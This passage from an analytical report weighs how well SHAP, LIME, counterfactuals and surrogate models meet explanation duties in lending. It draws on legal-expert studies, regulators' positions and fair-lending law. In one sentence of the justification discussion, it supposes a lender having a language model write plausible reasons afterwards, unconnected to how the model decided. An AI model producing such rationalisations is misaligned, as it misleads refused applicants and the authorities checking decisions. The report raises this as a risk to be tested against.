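Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the property scores, which are more doubtful. SHAP ranks first because of its two scores of five for faithfulness, yet Létoffé and colleagues found models in which exact SHAP values give zero to a feature that guarantees the output. If both scores were three, SHAP's total would fall to 0.67, level with DiCE and just behind Anchors. The scores of five also apply only to exact values, and Sovrano and colleagues warn that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful.

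The researchers say that a high score does not prove compliance, but they also describe it as a percentage of "regulatory alignment", which is misleading. A lender could use the highest-ranked method and still send a letter that leaves out the real reason for the refusal, and a score of 80% would not make that letter partly lawful. The scores are more useful for ruling methods out. LIME's low marks for stability, for example, are a good reason not to rely on a single run of it.

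### Tests of tools for US refusal notices

Tests on lending models are more informative than general scores. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in April 2022 and updated in July 2023, reports a study by the US nonprofit FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. The study evaluated tools from seven technology companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, along with several open-source tools.

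A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, lists SHAP among the open-source tools and gives the criteria as fidelity, consistency and usability. The researchers applied them to two legal tasks, giving reasons for refusals and complying with fair lending law. Usability is separate from the other two criteria, since a tool can correctly identify what lowered a score and still be of little use to an applicant who wants to raise it, as Cheon and colleagues found with SHAP. Regulation B does not require reasons to be useful in this way, so a notice listing such features could still be lawful.

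*Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, FinRegLab's fact sheet on the research, concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use. This is encouraging for lenders, but it is far weaker than a finding that a lender can run one of these tools and send out the result.

The CFPB has since withdrawn its two circulars on complex credit models, so lenders have less guidance. Each lender must now decide for itself how to show that a SHAP ranking meets the standard in Regulation B, and a court may disagree years later.

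### What legal experts made of the explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts to judge explanations of refused loans under the GDPR. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six people. In the scenario, the experts were legal advisers to a bank that used a random forest, which was right about 82% of the time on German credit data.

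Every expert saw a global SHAP plot and two of the three local explanations (SHAP, DiCE and LORE). LORE gives one rule that led to the decision and another that would have led to the opposite decision. Each expert judged the explanations for two refused customers, one the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one it had rated wrongly.

| Explanation | Experts | Clear to an average customer? | Good enough for contesting the decision? | Good enough for checking that it was lawful and fair? |
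|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly split | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly not | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Evenly split | No or undecided | Opinions varied |

The result for DiCE partly supports the defenders of counterfactuals. One expert thought DiCE would please customers, who could see what to improve before applying again, but did not see how it could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. Another pointed out that customers could use it to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly.

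The experts gave nearly the same answers for the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This is to be expected, because an explanation of the model's computation does not show when the prediction is wrong.

State and colleagues conclude that they cannot say that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. The study had too few participants to settle the matter, and the experts were guessing what an average customer would understand. The experts also saw plots, tables and rules with short descriptions, while a real applicant would normally get a letter. Several wanted plain text, and one called the explanations a good intermediate stage before the final product. The findings are therefore better evidence against sending customers the raw output than against using it to write a letter.

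Górski reports similar reactions from lawyers in earlier studies. The lawyers were shown texts in which LIME, SHAP or a related tool had highlighted the influential passages. They were unsure how to interpret the highlights because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. Tax lawyers also found technical explanations quite unlike the reasoning they knew. If lawyers struggle with these explanations, most borrowers probably will too.

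Putting the output into plain words is hard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. This explanation is clear only because it omits details the customer would need in order to object: whether their driving history raised or lowered the premium, and which other customers the insurer used for comparison.

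### Whether an authority can verify them

Most applicants cannot run the model, so they depend on an authority or a court to check what the lender tells them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) discusses cases from US federal and state bodies and the EU, and argues that explanation techniques from research can be too complex or too uncertain for policy use. The bodies in these cases differ greatly in funding and technical skill, so a small consumer agency may be unable to check a method that a central bank can.

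Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see a deeper problem in the lack of an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. An authority with access to the model can still check specific statements, such as a Shapley value or a counterfactual, by recalculating them. But it cannot tell from the recalculation whether the lender picked a suitable baseline, because the law does not name one.

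Financial supervisors have mostly approached explainability as a matter of model risk, the danger that a firm loses money or harms customers by relying on a faulty model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected their positions as of September 2025:

- The IAIS says that insurers could make the use of complex AI conditional on tools such as Shapley values or LIME. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it suggests that insurers consider simpler models.
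- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, wants banks to determine whether the level of explainability suits the use of each model.
- FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, looks more closely at applications whose decisions a firm must justify to clients, investors, employees or the authorities. It examines what drives the results and how the application behaves under different conditions.
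- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a firm must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it.

The last position is by far the strictest. In 2025, US and Japanese guidance let firms adjust their checks when a supplier would not reveal everything about its model. A US bank, for example, could rely more on testing how the model's outputs change when its inputs change.

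Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend letting a firm use a complex model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The firm would have to test regularly whether the outputs are stable, monitor them, improve its data controls and be ready to stop using the model quickly. When banks use such models to calculate how much capital they need, supervisors could limit the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the capital figure.

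The Swiss banking law centre CDBF turned this proposal into advice for banks. It suggests that they set explainability thresholds for each risk level, commission independent reviews that include SHAP and LIME tests, and record the reasons for every exemption.

The proposal is reasonable for managing a bank's own risks, but it does not help a bank that owes an applicant an explanation. A banking supervisor can decide that a model is safe enough for the bank to use, but it cannot waive the applicant's rights under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. A bank could therefore pass a supervisor's review and still be unable to give an applicant a lawful answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that most existing guidance on model risk does not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect.

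### Accurate explanations do not rule out discrimination

Suppose the 100 applicants in the earlier table belong to two groups of 50, and the lender refuses 18 people in one group and 4 in the other. The approval rates are then 64% and 92%. Each refused applicant gets an accurate letter about their income, debts or missed payment. The lender could have sent the same 22 letters if it had refused 11 people in each group, so even someone who read all of them could not tell which had happened.

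Whether the gap in approval rates is unlawful depends on whether the lender has a good enough reason for using these features and, in some legal systems, on whether another model would do the job with less harm to the disadvantaged group. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* calls the search for such alternatives a key part of US fair lending requirements and tests whether the tools can help with it. An explanation of the current model may suggest which feature to change, but the lender has to build the other model and compare the results to find out whether the change works.

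Researchers often claim that explanations make models fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024) found seven typical claims of this kind in 175 articles and set out important caveats. There is better support for the more modest claim that explanations help people find problems worth investigating, for example from Tan and colleagues' audit of COMPAS.

### The alternatives

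Rudin's proposal to use only interpretable models for important decisions would settle the second premise and make verification much easier. Rudin's supporters also question how much accuracy lenders would lose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Canadian report arguing that complex models do not always predict better. They also mention two less drastic options. The European Banking Authority has suggested that banks avoid unnecessary complexity, for instance by making developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The IAIS says that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, so that decisions would still come from an interpretable model.

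Using an interpretable model does not meet every duty, since someone still has to write a letter that borrowers can understand. But the burden of proof seems to belong with the lender. If an interpretable model predicts repayment about as well, the lender has little reason to give applicants an approximate explanation of a complex one.

Górski instead proposes justification, a reasoned argument like the one people expect from a judge. *A mapping of technical and legal desiderata of explanations*, by Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, also counts justification among the legal demands on an explanation. An applicant can answer such an argument point by point, which is hard to do with a list of SHAP values.

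The danger is that a justification may have nothing to do with how the model decided. Górski mentions the American *Loomis* case, in which the courts accepted a secret COMPAS score partly because there were separate reasons for the decision. A lender could likewise keep its model secret and have an employee or a language model write sensible reasons afterwards. Górski is working on language models that would draft justifications, constrained by a layer of logical rules. The rules might prevent invented facts, but the lender would still have to test whether the stated reasons influenced the refusal.

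A third view is that regulators should care less about explanations and more about whether a model works. Babic and Cohen, with Sara Gerke and Theodoros Evgeniou, made this case for medical AI in 2021 and recommended closer attention to safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials. The argument is convincing for a device that detects tumours, since patients mainly want the right diagnosis. It is weaker for loans. Tests could show that a credit model predicts default very well, but they would not tell an applicant that their file contains someone else's missed payment. A lender also cannot answer a request under Article 15 with an accuracy figure. Testing would be a good addition to the duty to explain. If the tests compare groups, it is the only one of these alternatives that directly measures whether a model treats them differently.

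The remaining option is to keep the complex model and put post-hoc methods under stricter rules. Before making any decisions, the lender would choose the method, the baseline, the distance measure and the list of features that may change. It would store these choices with the model version and the applicant's file so that an authority could repeat the calculation. Fresz and colleagues recommend keeping the explanation in a form that people can examine afterwards. If the explanation is ambiguous, they also recommend recording how the person who relied on it interpreted it.

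The lender would then test each explanation before sending it. For the invented applicant, the missed payment is among SHAP's top two features with either of the earlier baselines, but the shares SHAP assigns to income and the debt ratio depend heavily on the baseline. A careful lender would give the missed payment as a reason with some confidence and name the comparison group when mentioning income or the debt ratio. It would also rerun the model on every counterfactual in the letter.

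Fresz and colleagues and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues both see value in using several methods, but Fresz and colleagues warn that there is no established way to resolve disagreements between the methods. The lender could also choose convenient settings at the start, before they are fixed, unless a regulator sets them. This option is still better than what many firms probably do now, and it would give the fourth premise some substance. It does not make a complex model as easy to check as a simple one, so it makes most sense where the lender can show that the complex model is substantially better.

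### What each method can contribute to each duty

The table applies to a lender that has chosen suitable settings and checked the output against its model. The last column lists what the lender would have to add from other sources.

| Duty | Feature attribution | Surrogate model | Counterfactual | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The general importance of each feature | A readable outline of how the system tends to decide | Invented examples, since there is usually no decision yet | Why the controller uses these data, and the likely consequences |
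| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Each feature's share in the result, compared with a stated baseline | A simple rule, if it matches the model for this person | Changes to the data that would have led to a different result | The threshold and other rules around the model, and a check of the data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The main influences on the creditworthiness assessment | A rule that staff can discuss with the applicant | Changes that would have led to approval | The risks and significance of the processing, and a human review |
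| AI Act, Article 11 | Summaries of how the model uses its features | A compact description, with its fidelity | Very little, because it covers one case at a time | Design choices, the system's purpose and its documentation |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Help with interpreting outputs | An overview of the model, with warnings about where it is unreliable | Tests of how an output responds to changes | Accuracy, known risks, and staff with the power to override |
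| AI Act, Article 86 | The main factors in the system's output | A simple rule, if it matches the model for this person | An example of what would have changed the output | The system's role in the whole procedure, including what staff did |
| ECOA and Regulation B | A ranking from which to choose the principal reasons | Possible reasons, which may be wrong for this applicant | A target for the next application, which may omit a principal reason | Evidence that the listed reasons are specific and reflect what the lender considered |
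| Non-discrimination law | Features to investigate as possible proxies | Patterns to compare with actual outcomes | Whether changing a recorded trait changes the decision | Results for each group, the lender's grounds for using the features, and tests of alternative models |
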